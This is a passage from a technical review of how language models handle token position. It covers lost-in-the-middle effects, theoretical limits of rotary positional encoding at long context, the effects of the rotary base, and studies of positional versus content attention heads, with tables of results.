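The other passages made the task harder because they were the search results that looked most relevant to the question. Liu and colleagues therefore added a simpler test in which models looked up a random string in a list. Some models again did worst when the string was in the middle, while Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every position. Putting the request both before and after the list made accuracy nearly perfect, but the same change hardly affected how accuracy varied with position on the Wikipedia questions.

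On longer inputs, the results are closer to what we would expect if models struggled with distances that were rare in training. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on up to 128K tokens and found that they generally did best with evidence near the end of the input. Evidence in the middle was often easier to use than evidence at the start, although some models favoured the start.

Models also favour certain positions in very short inputs, where every distance is common. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to predicting the next word. They moved the window one word at a time so that the same words appeared at every position. They tested two models with learned absolute encodings and two with rotary encoding.

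In all four models, recent words contributed most, and their advantage grew in later layers. The opening words had a smaller advantage, mainly in early layers. Scrambling the words left these patterns almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99. The method therefore separates position from content very well, but it doesn't measure whether a position's influence leads to mistakes. Recent words are often the most useful for predicting the next one, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a positional shortcut.

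Training on long text can reduce a model's difficulty in using facts from the middle of its context. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through such training. On inputs of 16K to 64K tokens, the model initially gave the correct answer a much lower probability when the relevant fact was 30% to 80% of the way through. This disadvantage shrank substantially as training continued.

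### Placement in recent models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test with newer models, placing the answer in one of five positions. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still showed a slight U-shape, and letting DeepSeek's models reason before answering made their results more even across positions.

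With 500 questions per position, gaps of two or three points could be largely due to chance. The gap was larger in some other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The new test was easier in one respect, because Li and colleagues chose the other documents at random rather than for their relevance. The improvement since 2023 therefore reflects less distracting documents as well as better models.

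The task can reverse the effect. In *MGAL* (2026), a set of long-document tests in several languages, models did worst in the middle of the document on questions about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when restoring a missing sentence. The researchers attribute this to surface clues such as repeated words and simple connectors, so high accuracy in the middle does not show that the models understood that part well.

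Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied placement and distraction separately. They put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64K tokens of other text. That text consisted of solved mathematics problems, unanswered mathematics problems, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news. For four recent models, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed accuracy by these numbers of points:

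| Model | Solved problems, 8K | Solved problems, 64K | Unanswered problems, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −20 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −56 |

Each score comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. The large losses among unanswered problems occurred even at 8K, which is short for these models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less at 64K (18 points) than at 8K. If rare distances caused the losses, they would be larger at 64K than at 8K. The problem to solve is also hard to identify among similar unanswered ones, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully separate this distraction from sensitivity to position.

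Their tests of five earlier models suggest the same thing. When the question was in the middle of the input, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. MiMo-v2-Flash's score fell from 96% to 8% among 64K tokens of solved problems but rose two points among ordinary prose. Qwen2.5-7B, however, lost 30 points at 64K even among ordinary prose, so similar problems nearby cannot fully explain its weakness in the middle.

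## The limits of rotary attention in long contexts

Training on more long text can help a model that has seen too few long distances, and more varied examples can discourage a positional shortcut. But two theoretical papers from 2026 argue that the rotation formula itself fails at long range, in which case neither remedy would be enough. Both papers analyse single attention scores, so their results don't establish how much this failure would limit a whole model.

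### The score as a sum of rotating terms

As in the analysis of the fixed-offset task, each rotary channel adds one cosine to a score. For a fixed query and key at distance D, this gives

S(D) = Σ aᵣ cos(Dθᵣ + φᵣ)

θᵣ is the speed of channel r. The channel's strength, aᵣ, is the product of the query's and key's lengths in that channel, and φᵣ is the angle between the query and key in that channel before rotation.

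The difference between two keys' scores has the same form as a single score, because subtracting one cosine from another of the same frequency gives a third cosine of that frequency. A result about how one score varies with distance therefore also applies to the difference between two scores.

### Why rankings become unreliable

In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) study how this sum changes as the context grows. They keep the query and key fixed and treat the distance as random.

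A channel that completes many turns within the context contributes positively about as often as negatively, so its average contribution is close to zero. The score summed over many such channels, turning at different speeds, behaves like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, even though the formula determines every value exactly. In a longer context, slower channels also complete many turns and add to this noise.

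This undermines two properties that make attention useful, one of which is a preference for nearby tokens. In a short context, the slow channels can give a key a higher score when it is near than when it is far. Once every channel has rotated many times, the near and far scores come from almost the same distribution, and the far score is higher about half the time.

Rotary attention also stops ranking tokens consistently in long contexts. If two keys are placed in turn at the same position, the difference between their scores also becomes noise around zero, so the key that scores higher at one distance scores lower at about half of the others. Du and colleagues prove that the probability of failure approaches 0.5 in both cases, and that a score can stay the same when the key moves or when a different token replaces it.

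Unlike the collapse that unfamiliar angles cause, these failures could occur even if a model had trained on every angle in every channel. The ranking of two keys by attention score would still change with distance.

### What raising the rotary base does

Raising the rotary base slows every channel except the fastest, which is how NTK-aware scaling extends the context window. These are the effects in a head with 64 channels and a context of 32,768 tokens:

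| Rotary base | Channels that complete at least one turn | Angle per token in channel 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.57° |
| 500,000 | 42 | 0.081° |
| 10,000,000 | 34 | 0.018° |

A higher base slows the rotation of the channels, so fewer of them turn often enough to act as noise, and a match between two words keeps its advantage over longer distances. But moving a token one place then changes the slowed channels by a smaller angle, which makes the scores of neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Du and colleagues prove that adjusting the base cannot preserve both long-range matching and the ability to distinguish neighbouring positions, since improving one weakens the other.

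An earlier result shows how large the base must be for the first of these purposes. Xu, Men and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, compared a key similar to the query with a random key. They assumed that all the coordinates of queries and keys are independent random numbers with the same standard deviation σ, and that the similar key equals the query plus a small error that averages zero. Rotating a vector by an angle and taking its dot product with the original gives its squared length multiplied by the cosine of the angle. On average, the similar key therefore beats the random one by

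2σ² Σ cos(Dθᵣ)

When this sum is negative, attention favours random tokens over similar ones. Xu and colleagues calculated the smallest base that keeps the sum from going negative at any distance in the context:

| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4K | 27,000 |
| 8K | 84,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million |
| 1M | 510 million |

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32K contexts with rotary bases from 10,000 to a trillion. Perplexity hardly differed, but accuracy at finding one sentence among many similar ones fell sharply when the base was below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low retrieval accuracy.

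Another of their experiments separates this limit from the problem of unfamiliar angles. With a base of 500, even the slowest channel completes about 1.4 turns in 4,096 tokens, so longer inputs bring no new angles. Llama 2 fine-tuned with this base kept a low perplexity at 128K tokens but failed to retrieve information from contexts as short as 1K. The change of base could have disrupted what the model learned in pretraining, but a two-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with a base of 100 and a window of 4,096 tokens had a similar weakness. It could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens.

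The calculated limits are approximate. Llama 2's original base of 10,000 should support less than 2K tokens, yet RULER uses the model's score at 4K as its passing standard. Xu and colleagues note that stacked layers can carry information further than a single layer. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026) derives other lower bounds on the base, including one that resembles the minimum sampling rate needed to record a signal correctly.

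A higher base can also make it harder for a model to generalise beyond its training window. In the example with 32,768 tokens, raising the base from 10,000 to 10 million increases the number of channels that never complete a turn from 4 to 30, and longer inputs rotate all of these to angles the model didn't see in training. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka et al., 2026) found that a higher base improved interpolation but reduced extrapolation.

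Whether slower rotation helps also depends on the text. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, it helps when the distances between related tokens grow with the context length, as they approximately do in natural language. It can fail when the relevant distance stays fixed, as when the task is to return the token two positions back.

### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

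The bell-curve approximation that Du and colleagues use requires that no single channel dominates the score, but trained models can break this condition. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu and colleagues examined 40,960 comparisons between pairs of keys in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. A single slow channel accounted for 92% of the total squared strength. It turned by only 31 degrees over 32,768 tokens, so most of the strength in these comparisons was still far from behaving like noise at that length.

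Wu and colleagues therefore allow the channels to have any strengths, and define two failures that they can measure in trained models.

**Semantic reversal** occurs when distance alone changes which of two keys scores higher. Let Δ(D) = S₁(D) − S₂(D) be the difference between their scores when both are at distance D, with the keys labelled so that Δ(0) is positive. A reversal occurs wherever Δ(D) is negative. In the paper's example, a query from the word "country" gives "France" a higher score than "chair" at distance zero but a lower one further away. The reversal rate is the share of distances in the context at which Δ(D) is negative.

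**Positional insensitivity** is a failure to distinguish neighbouring positions. It occurs when moving a key by one token changes the score by less than a chosen threshold ζ, relative to the overall strength of the channels:

|S(D + 1) − S(D)| / √(Σ aᵣ²) < ζ

Dividing by the overall strength prevents a head from appearing more sensitive just because its vectors are longer.

Both failures depend on the fast share, which is √(Σ aᵣ²) computed over the fast channels, divided by the same quantity computed over all channels. It ranges from 0, when the fast channels contribute nothing, to 1, when they contribute everything. A larger share helps reduce insensitivity but can cause more reversals.

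### An example with two channels

Suppose that the difference between two keys depends on one fast channel, which turns by 60 degrees per token, and one slow channel, which turns by 0.01 degrees. Let f be the strength of the fast channel and s the strength of the slow one, with f² + s² = 1, so that f is also the fast share:

Δ(D) = s cos(0.01° × D) + f cos(60° × D)

Over six tokens, the fast cosine takes the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, while the slow cosine hardly changes. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.6, the difference at short distances varies between 1.4 and 0.2, so the first key always scores higher. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.8, the difference falls to −0.2 at every sixth distance, where the second key scores higher.

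The slow channel needs 36,000 tokens for a full turn. As the context grows towards that length, the slow channel stops protecting the order of the keys:

| Fast share f | Largest one-token change | Reversal rate, 1,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens | 36,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 17% | 32% | 50% |

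Suppose a task needs a one-token change of at least 0.5 and tolerates reversals at no more than 10% of distances. In a context of 1,000 tokens, a fast share of 0.5 or 0.6 meets both requirements. At 9,000 tokens no share does, because any share of 0.5 or more gives a reversal rate of at least 13%. The limit for this pair of keys is about 8,400 tokens.

Raising the base enough to halve the slow channel's speed postpones the problem. At 9,000 tokens and a fast share of 0.6, the reversal rate drops from 17% to about 1%. The fast channel keeps its speed in this example, but a real head has many channels between these two, and a higher base slows those as well.

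### The bound on context length

Wu and colleagues turn this conflict into a theorem about a head with any number of channels. They count a channel as fast if it turns far enough over the whole context, so the fast group grows with the context length L. The argument then has three steps:

1. Every remaining channel turns by less than Γ/L per token, where Γ is a constant that depends on the base and on the precision of the approximation. These channels can therefore contribute less and less to a one-token change as L grows. To keep that change at ζ, the fast share must be at least (ζ − Γ√h/L)/R, where h is the number of channels and R is an upper limit on the change.
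2. Over the context, the fast channels average almost zero, while their variance is about half their squared strength, because the square of a cosine averages one half. A larger fast share thus means bigger swings around a smaller steady difference, which raises the lowest possible reversal rate.
3. Since the required share rises with L, so does the lowest possible reversal rate. Beyond some length it exceeds the tolerated rate, and the comparison must fail at least one of the two requirements.

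The theorem applies to heads that rotate every channel at the standard speeds. It also assumes that the query and keys stay the same at every length, that the differences are close enough to normally distributed, and that the chosen tolerances fall within a certain range. Such a head may still fail in contexts shorter than the bound.

The guarantee is weak at the lengths current models use. As long as even one channel is slow, two keys may differ mainly in that channel, so their order stays stable while the fast channels provide some sensitivity to position. Unless ζ is above about 85% of R, the formulas don't rule out any length until every channel counts as fast, which happens at about 520 million tokens with Qwen3-8B's rotation speeds and an error tolerance of 0.1. The constant in the proof is deliberately cautious, but even the much smaller one that Wu and colleagues fitted to trained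 models gives about 5 million tokens. The theorem proves that the conflict exists, but measurements are needed to determine how much it matters in an ordinary context.

### Measuring the failures in 49 task settings

Wu and colleagues built RoPE Profiler to make such measurements. It saves queries and keys while a model works on a benchmark, then recalculates their scores at every distance up to the input length. From these scores it estimates an average reversal rate and an average one-token change. It uses the roughly 5% of the model's heads whose fast share varied most between tasks.

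The researchers applied the tool to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 settings, each a task at a particular length or difficulty. They ranked the settings separately for each failure and combined the two ranks into a scale from 0% to 100%. A setting scores above 50% if it ranks worse for semantic reversal than for positional insensitivity. Some of the results are:

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
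|---|---|---|
| Counting objects, 16K | 77% | 80% |
| Tracking an object's location, 16K | 74% | 68% |
| Tracking an object's location, 8K | 38% | 57% |
| Deduction from rules, 3,000 tokens | 51% | 43% |
| Deduction from rules, 500 tokens | 21% | 16% |
| Retrieval by key, medium difficulty, 8K | 23% | 8% |
| Item before or after a target, 3K | 99% | 26% |

Reasoning tasks tended to rank worse for reversal, and tasks that retrieve items by key tended to rank worse for insensitivity. The rankings for Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.66. They differed most clearly on finding the item next to a target in a list, which was among the settings most prone to reversal in Qwen but not in Llama.

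Length explains part of this pattern. The score for deduction from rules more than doubles in both models from 500 to 3,000 tokens, even though the task is the same. The shortest reasoning settings look more like retrieval than like longer reasoning. The scale compares ranks within these 49 settings, so it can't show that either failure causes the wrong answers.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers adjusted the fast channels in the selected heads without retraining. They weakened these channels, or stopped them from rotating, in settings more prone to reversal, and strengthened them in the others. At least one adjustment raised accuracy in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. The largest gains were 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama.

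These gains are the best results of a search over three possible adjustments for each setting, plus four more for settings that did not improve. The researchers chose the best adjustment on the same examples used to measure the gain, and they acknowledge that the choices need testing on new examples. The gains were also measured on few examples. Qwen's 20-point gain in counting objects was an increase from 1 to 6 correct answers out of 25, and Llama's 25-point gain in finding adjacent items was an increase from 0 to 3 out of 12.

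In a larger test of 150 questions, the models had to identify the first, second or third topic of a conversation. Strengthening the fast channels raised Qwen's accuracy from 58% to 66% and Llama's from 74% to 80%. There was little room to strengthen them further in Llama, where doubling their strength reduced accuracy to 35%.

The experiment tested changes only in the direction that the diagnosis recommended, so it cannot show that the opposite change would have been worse. The recommendation clearly failed in one case, Qwen's task of finding adjacent items at 3K tokens. That task had the highest reversal score, but every attempt to weaken or freeze the fast channels lowered accuracy from 50%. This is consistent with Qwen needing those channels to distinguish neighbouring items, although the task had only 12 examples.

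### From single scores to whole models

Wu and colleagues' bound applies when one comparison must be both stable and sensitive to position. A model can avoid this by using some heads to select by content and others by position. The theorem also assumes fixed query and key vectors, whereas in a real model earlier layers adjust them to the context. Whether a reversed score leads to a wrong answer depends on the other tokens in the softmax and on later layers.

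Dividing the work between heads does not solve the problem that Du and colleagues describe, because a content head also becomes unreliable once its slow channels have rotated many times. They tested larger architectures and concluded that even many heads and layers are not enough to escape the limits. They think long-context transformers may need fundamentally new ways to encode position. Wu and colleagues agree that the limits are intrinsic, but think rotary encoding can still be improved considerably by giving heads different roles and adjusting their frequencies.

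If some channels are left unrotated, as in p-RoPE, they add the same constant to a key's score at every distance. If this constant favours the right key, it can prevent the reversal rate from approaching one half. But it cancels out when we compare the same key at two positions, so it does not help the model distinguish near positions from far ones.

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules a rotary transformer can represent when it rounds numbers to a fixed precision, as real computers do. It proves that a rotary head can look back a fixed number of tokens, but this is guaranteed only up to a length that depends on the precision.

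Rotations almost repeat, so a token far from the target can score nearly as high as the target itself. Consider a head that uses only the fastest channel, which rotates by one radian per token. A token 44 places from the target scores 99.98% of the maximum, because 44 radians is close to seven full turns. A token 710 places away scores 99.9999998%. Keeping the target clearly ahead therefore requires larger scores and finer precision as the context grows. As on the fixed-offset task, using many channels makes near-ties less common.

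Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer whose rotations repeat exactly can check whether a position is even, or a multiple of any other fixed number, at every length. They trained small models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The best models with exactly repeating rotations perfectly recognised strings of even length and strings that repeat "ab". No model with ordinary rotary encoding generalised perfectly on either task at any of the seven bases tested.

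Other tasks in the same experiments show a drawback of the preference for local offsets. The scores are the greatest lengths up to which models made no errors, averaged over training runs. Rotary models beat models without an encoding at six of the seven bases on recognising strings that end in a given letter, where the answer is one step back. On strings that start with a given letter, however, models without an encoding averaged 471 symbols and rotary models between 147 and 403, depending on the base. On strings that contain "ab" anywhere, the averages were 93 without an encoding and 46 to 62 with rotary encoding.

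On both single-letter tasks, the usual base of 10,000 gave a lower average than either higher or lower bases. On the "ab" task, a base of a trillion was worse still. Jerad and colleagues conclude that the best base depends on the task, and suggest leaving some channels unrotated when a model must combine distant information with local order.

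## Position and content in trained rotary models

Limits on single attention scores do not determine how much a trained model depends on exact positions, and two studies of this seem to conflict. In one, a Llama model answered questions almost as well after researchers altered some of the word order or position numbers. In the other, models that could follow matching letters through long inputs failed when they had to count steps instead.

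### Scores as a sum of distance and content

T5 bias and ALiBi add a distance term to the content score, so moving a token changes its score by the same amount whatever the token is. Rotary encoding doesn't guarantee this, because the same move can raise one key's score and lower another's. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, found that the scores in a trained Llama 3.2 model are nevertheless close to the sum of a content term and a distance term.

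They first described each score as the sum of three numbers, one for the distance, one for the query and one for the key. The result had a correlation of 0.865 with the true scores. The query's number has no effect on attention, because it raises all of that query's scores equally and the softmax cancels it. Han and Ji therefore kept one query fixed and calculated its score with every key at every distance, including distances at which the key did not actually stand. These scores were close to

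s(q, k, D) ≈ f(q, D) + g(q, k)

where f depends on how strongly the query favours distance D, and g on how well the query matches the key. The correlation rose to 0.947.

The sum arises from a few slow channels in which the keys are unusually long and almost the same for every token. Suppose that the query has length 1 in such a channel, and that two keys point in the opposite direction with lengths 9 and 11. These are their scores before the channel has turned and after it has turned by 30 degrees:

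| Key | No turn | 30-degree turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 9 | −9.0 | −7.8 | +1.2 |
| Length 11 | −11.0 | −9.5 | +1.5 |

Distance raises both keys' scores by a similar amount, so the gap between the scores hardly changes. The large component that the keys share produces the distance term, and the small difference between them produces the content term. A fast channel would soon rotate by half a turn, which would change the scores to 9 and 11 and reverse which key scores higher.

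Han and Ji prove that the sum becomes accurate when the slow channels dominate, their keys vary little, and any channel whose query and key start out nearly opposite turns only slightly within the training window. Formulas for f and g based on these channels gave a correlation of 0.959. Randomly initialised models don't show the pattern, so it probably develops in training. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) also found that the largest values in queries and keys tend to lie in channels that complete only part of a turn.

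A correlation of 0.959 leaves about 8% of the variation in scores unexplained. That remainder could still determine which token a head attends to most, because the softmax magnifies small differences between the highest scores.

### Disturbing word order and position numbers

Han and Ji then tested how well Llama models tolerate errors in position. For a chosen share of tokens, they shuffled the input words, shuffled the keys inside each attention layer, or added random offsets to the keys' position numbers.

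The undisturbed model had a perplexity of 3.688 on scientific papers. Shuffling 1% of the tokens over distances of up to 1,000 places raised it by only 0.02. Moving the position numbers of 1% of tokens by up to ten places raised it by 0.01.

They also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. Tokens moved by at most five places. The undisturbed model scored 42.53, and the disturbed versions scored:

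| Share disturbed | Word order | Order of keys | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.37 | 42.33 | 42.74 |
| 5% | 42.34 | 41.98 | 42.42 |
| 10% | 41.44 | 41.15 | 42.44 |
| 50% | 37.39 | 35.11 | 37.19 |

The results at 5% are weak evidence on whether the model needs exact positions, because even a head that had to find one particular place would usually succeed. Suppose it needs the key exactly 20 places back, and 5% of keys have position numbers that are wrong by one to five places. The right key keeps its number 95% of the time, and another key takes that number only about 5% of the time, so the target is undisturbed in roughly 90% of cases. When half the numbers are wrong, that falls to about 30%. The model still kept 87% of its Qasper score in that test, which is much better evidence that most of its answers did not depend on exact positions.

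The effect of shuffling words also depends on the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, disturbed the input of eight language models on several benchmarks. Two of these, MNLI and ANLI, test whether a model can tell if one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. With the words shuffled, the four open models kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but at most 27% on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool strong models. Among the other benchmarks, scores fell most on a test of grammatical judgement, while models kept most of their score on a sentiment test.

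Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap between MNLI and ANLI to superficial cues that remain in the damaged text, such as negation in a contradictory sentence. They tested this on 368 new items that no model could have seen. When they removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on items written in MNLI's style than on items written without the cues. Qasper's questions may likewise be answerable from words that remain recognisable after small moves, so the Qasper result doesn't show that Llama would tolerate the same disturbance on every task.

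Preserving the overall order of positions seems to matter more than preserving the exact distances between them. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) describes training a model on altered position numbers and using its output as a teaching signal. Shifts that skipped some numbers but kept the order worked best, and multiplying the numbers by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 gave moderate gains. Rearranging large blocks gave little benefit and could reduce accuracy. Removing the position encoding from the altered version was highly damaging.

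### Measuring positional and content heads

In their 2025 paper *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues define two kinds of attention-head behaviour by what happens to the scores when tokens swap positions. A head acts positionally if each position keeps its score regardless of which token is there, and symbolically, as a content head does, if each score moves with its token.

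To measure how much an attention head in a trained model relies on position or content, researchers swap two blocks of text and compare the attention each place receives before and after. Suppose a head gives the first block an attention weight of 0.8 and the second 0.1. After the swap, a purely positional head would still give the two places 0.8 and 0.1, while a pure content head would give them 0.1 and 0.8. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the new pair of weights and the original pair. The content score is the cosine similarity between the new pair and the original pair reversed. In this example, the positional head has a positional score of 1 and a content score of about 0.25, and the content head has the opposite scores. The full measure averages over many swaps, giving more weight to those with a large difference in attention.

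Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can score highly on both measures only if it spreads its attention almost evenly. They show that the variation in a head's attention scores cannot exceed a combined measure of how far the head departs from the two pure behaviours.

They applied the measure to Gemma 2 2B with a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. Early layers relied more on position and later layers more on content. Within heads, slow rotary channels behaved like content heads and moderately fast ones like positional heads. The fastest channels often scored high on both measures because their attention was nearly uniform.

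Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, reached a similar result without running any text through the models. Bento measured how much rotation changes the product of a head's query and key matrices, relative to the size of the unrotated product, and averaged this over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A value of zero means that moving between those distances cannot change the head's scores. In four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads that behaved more like induction heads had lower values, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The measure shows how much a head could use position, which may differ from how much it does on a particular input.

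### Counting steps and following letters

The second of the two conflicting studies, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), uses two tasks with the same structure, one requiring counting and the other matching.

In the number task, the last token gives the number of steps to move back. If the model lands on another number, it moves back again by that amount, and it stops when it reaches a letter. For example, in

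k m p r 3 5 2

the final 2 leads two places back to the 3, which leads three places back to m. The answer is m.

In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and the second letter of a pair leads to the earlier pair that begins with it. In

a4 b3 c2 d1 fb gc hf

the final pair, hf, leads to fb, which leads to b3. The answer is b3.

The researchers trained a 12-layer rotary decoder with one attention head per layer on each task. Every sequence had 17 tokens and required between one and four moves. Both models learned their tasks, and accuracy reached its maximum once the heads had become clearly either positional or content-based. The letter model used only content heads. The number model used positional heads to follow the steps and content heads in later layers to carry the answer forward.

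The number model solved each chain from the far end. In the example above, the token 3 first copies the letter m from three places back. In a later layer, the final token copies that m from the 3, two places back. Longer chains need more positional heads in successive layers, so the model learned one-move problems first and four-move problems last. The letter model learned all four lengths at almost the same time.

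### How rotation can count or match

Urrutia and colleagues show that one rotary channel is enough for a single move in either task. For counting, every key is the same vector v. The query for the number n is v turned back by n steps, so its score at distance D is

s = cos((D − n)θ)

This is highest at D = n, regardless of which token is there. The fixed-offset models learned the same kind of alignment for one distance, but here each number needs a query at a different angle. In one layer of the trained number model, the queries and keys in the most influential channel had a similar arrangement.

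For matching, each letter of the alphabet has its own angle. With eight letters, the angles are ω = 45 degrees apart. A key turns according to its first letter and a query according to its second, which gives

s = cos(mω + Dθ)

where m is the number of places between the two letters in the alphabet. If the channel is slow enough, Dθ stays small and a matching letter scores highest at any distance within the chosen maximum length.

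A content head alone cannot solve the counting task, because swapping two possible answers changes which one is correct, but the head would still give the old one. A positional head alone fails at the matching task because it attends to the same place even when the matching pair has moved.

The constructions also differ in how clearly the right token stands out. For counting, the gap between the highest and second-highest score cannot exceed 2π²/n² for an input of n tokens. To see why, mark the angles 0, θ, 2θ and so on up to nθ around a circle. There are n + 1 angles, so at least two must lie within 360/n degrees of each other, and the distance between those two almost repeats a full rotation. This produces a near-tie like those in Jerad and colleagues' single-channel example. For matching, the gap cannot exceed 1 − cos(ω − nθ) while nθ is smaller than ω. With eight letters and a channel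 that turns by 0.0027 radians per token, as in one layer of the trained letter model, the limits are:

| Input length | Largest gap when counting | Largest gap when matching |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.0079 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

Without rotation, the gap for matching would stay at about 0.29 regardless of input length, but attention dilution would still reduce the weight on the right token in both tasks.

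### Longer inputs in the trained models

To test length generalisation, the researchers added tokens before the part of the sequence that contained the answer. The moves did not change, so the answer never depended on the added tokens. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs of up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length, while the number model barely generalised.

The result is in the predicted direction, but the single-channel formulas don't describe the trained models exactly. The limit for matching in the table falls to zero at about 290 tokens, yet the letter model worked far beyond that, probably because its heads combine many channels. The rotary models in the fixed-offset task remained accurate at three times their training length, so counting back does not always fail on slightly longer inputs. Those models had to find only one distance, while the number model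 had to distinguish many. It had also trained only on sequences of exactly 17 tokens, so it could have learned rules tied to that length.

### Counting and matching in large language models

Urrutia and colleagues gave one-move versions of the tasks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The prompts explained the rules, included three worked examples and asked for only the answer, with reasoning turned off. These are average accuracies over five runs:

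| Items | GPT-5.4: number | Letter | GPT-5.5: number | Letter | Claude: number | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 96% | 55% | 87% | 40% | 92% |
| 16 | 87% | 98% | 56% | 95% | 34% | 89% |
| 32 | 45% | 99% | 23% | 96% | 15% | 88% |
| 64 | 14% | 98% | 12% | 84% | 8% | 87% |
| 100 | 8% | 85% | 7% | 66% | 6% | 86% |
| 300 | 6% | 40% | 4% | 50% | 5% | 80% |

All three models became unreliable at counting within a few dozen items, a tiny fraction of the input they accept. Matching stayed reliable on much longer inputs, but it also deteriorated in the two GPT models.

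The researchers kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task with 16 items, which excluded GPT-4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but set no such requirement for the number task. This favoured the letter task and makes the average gap between the tasks hard to interpret, though it can't explain why GPT-5.4's counting fell from 98% to 8%. Longer lists also allow larger numbers, so the models may have had to count further as well as ignore more items. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed how these models encode position, so the failures cannot be attributed to rotary encoding. The test also doesn't show how well the models count when they can write out the steps.

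### One head for position

Rotary models may rely on very few heads for exact position. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained six-layer decoders to report the distance between two marked words. The rotary model learned this task better than models using the other encodings tested. Switching off a single head in its first layer reduced accuracy by about 60%, while switching off any other head had almost no effect.

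This concentration did not appear in a model without position encoding, or in a rotary model trained to count marked words regardless of position. Gu and colleagues argue that it arises because rotary encoding multiplies content by position. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a small early advantage for one head grows exponentially as the training signal passes back through the layers. When they applied rotary encoding to only one or two heads, accuracy stayed close to its best, so the other heads did not need it for this task.

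DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which gives every head a rotated part and an unrotated part, spread positional processing more widely, so no single head was essential. Accuracy on distances fell from 92.6% to 88.3%, but accuracy on counting marked words rose from 69.4% to 97.4%. Gu and colleagues suggest that concentrating positional processing in few heads contributes to rotary encoding's difficulties with longer inputs, but they did not test this.

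### Why prose tolerates errors that counting does not

Llama's tolerance depends on how quickly the distance term changes. Near-additive scores alone do not explain the tolerance, because the counting head constructed by Urrutia and colleagues is perfectly additive too. All that head's keys are identical, so its score depends only on the query and the distance. In a channel that turns by 0.0027 radians per token, moving a key five places changes the angle by less than one degree. In the channels that the number model used most in its early layers, which turn by about 0.87 radians per token, the same move changes the angle by about 248 degrees.

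A model can often answer a question about a research paper by finding the right passage, and slow channels and content heads can find it even if some words are a few places out of position. In the number task, an error of one place gives the wrong answer, so a model can tolerate disturbed positions in prose and still fail at counting.

Jet-Long collapsed without its protected region, which showed that even tasks without counting need exact local positions to some extent. Han and Ji's disturbances were milder, since at least half of the tokens kept their correct position numbers.

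Some tasks require a model both to match content and to count positions from the match. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) asked models to find a given character in a string and return the character at a given offset from it. For the string RTKBMQ, the character B and the offset −2, the answer is T. A model with rotary encoding averaged only 11% accuracy.

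The researchers blame the way a rotary channel combines content with distance. The angle between the query and the key before rotation depends on the content of both tokens, so changing the content also changes the distance at which the score is highest. Their alternative, PoPE, lets content determine only the lengths of the vectors and replaces this angle with a learned constant. It reached 95% on the same task.

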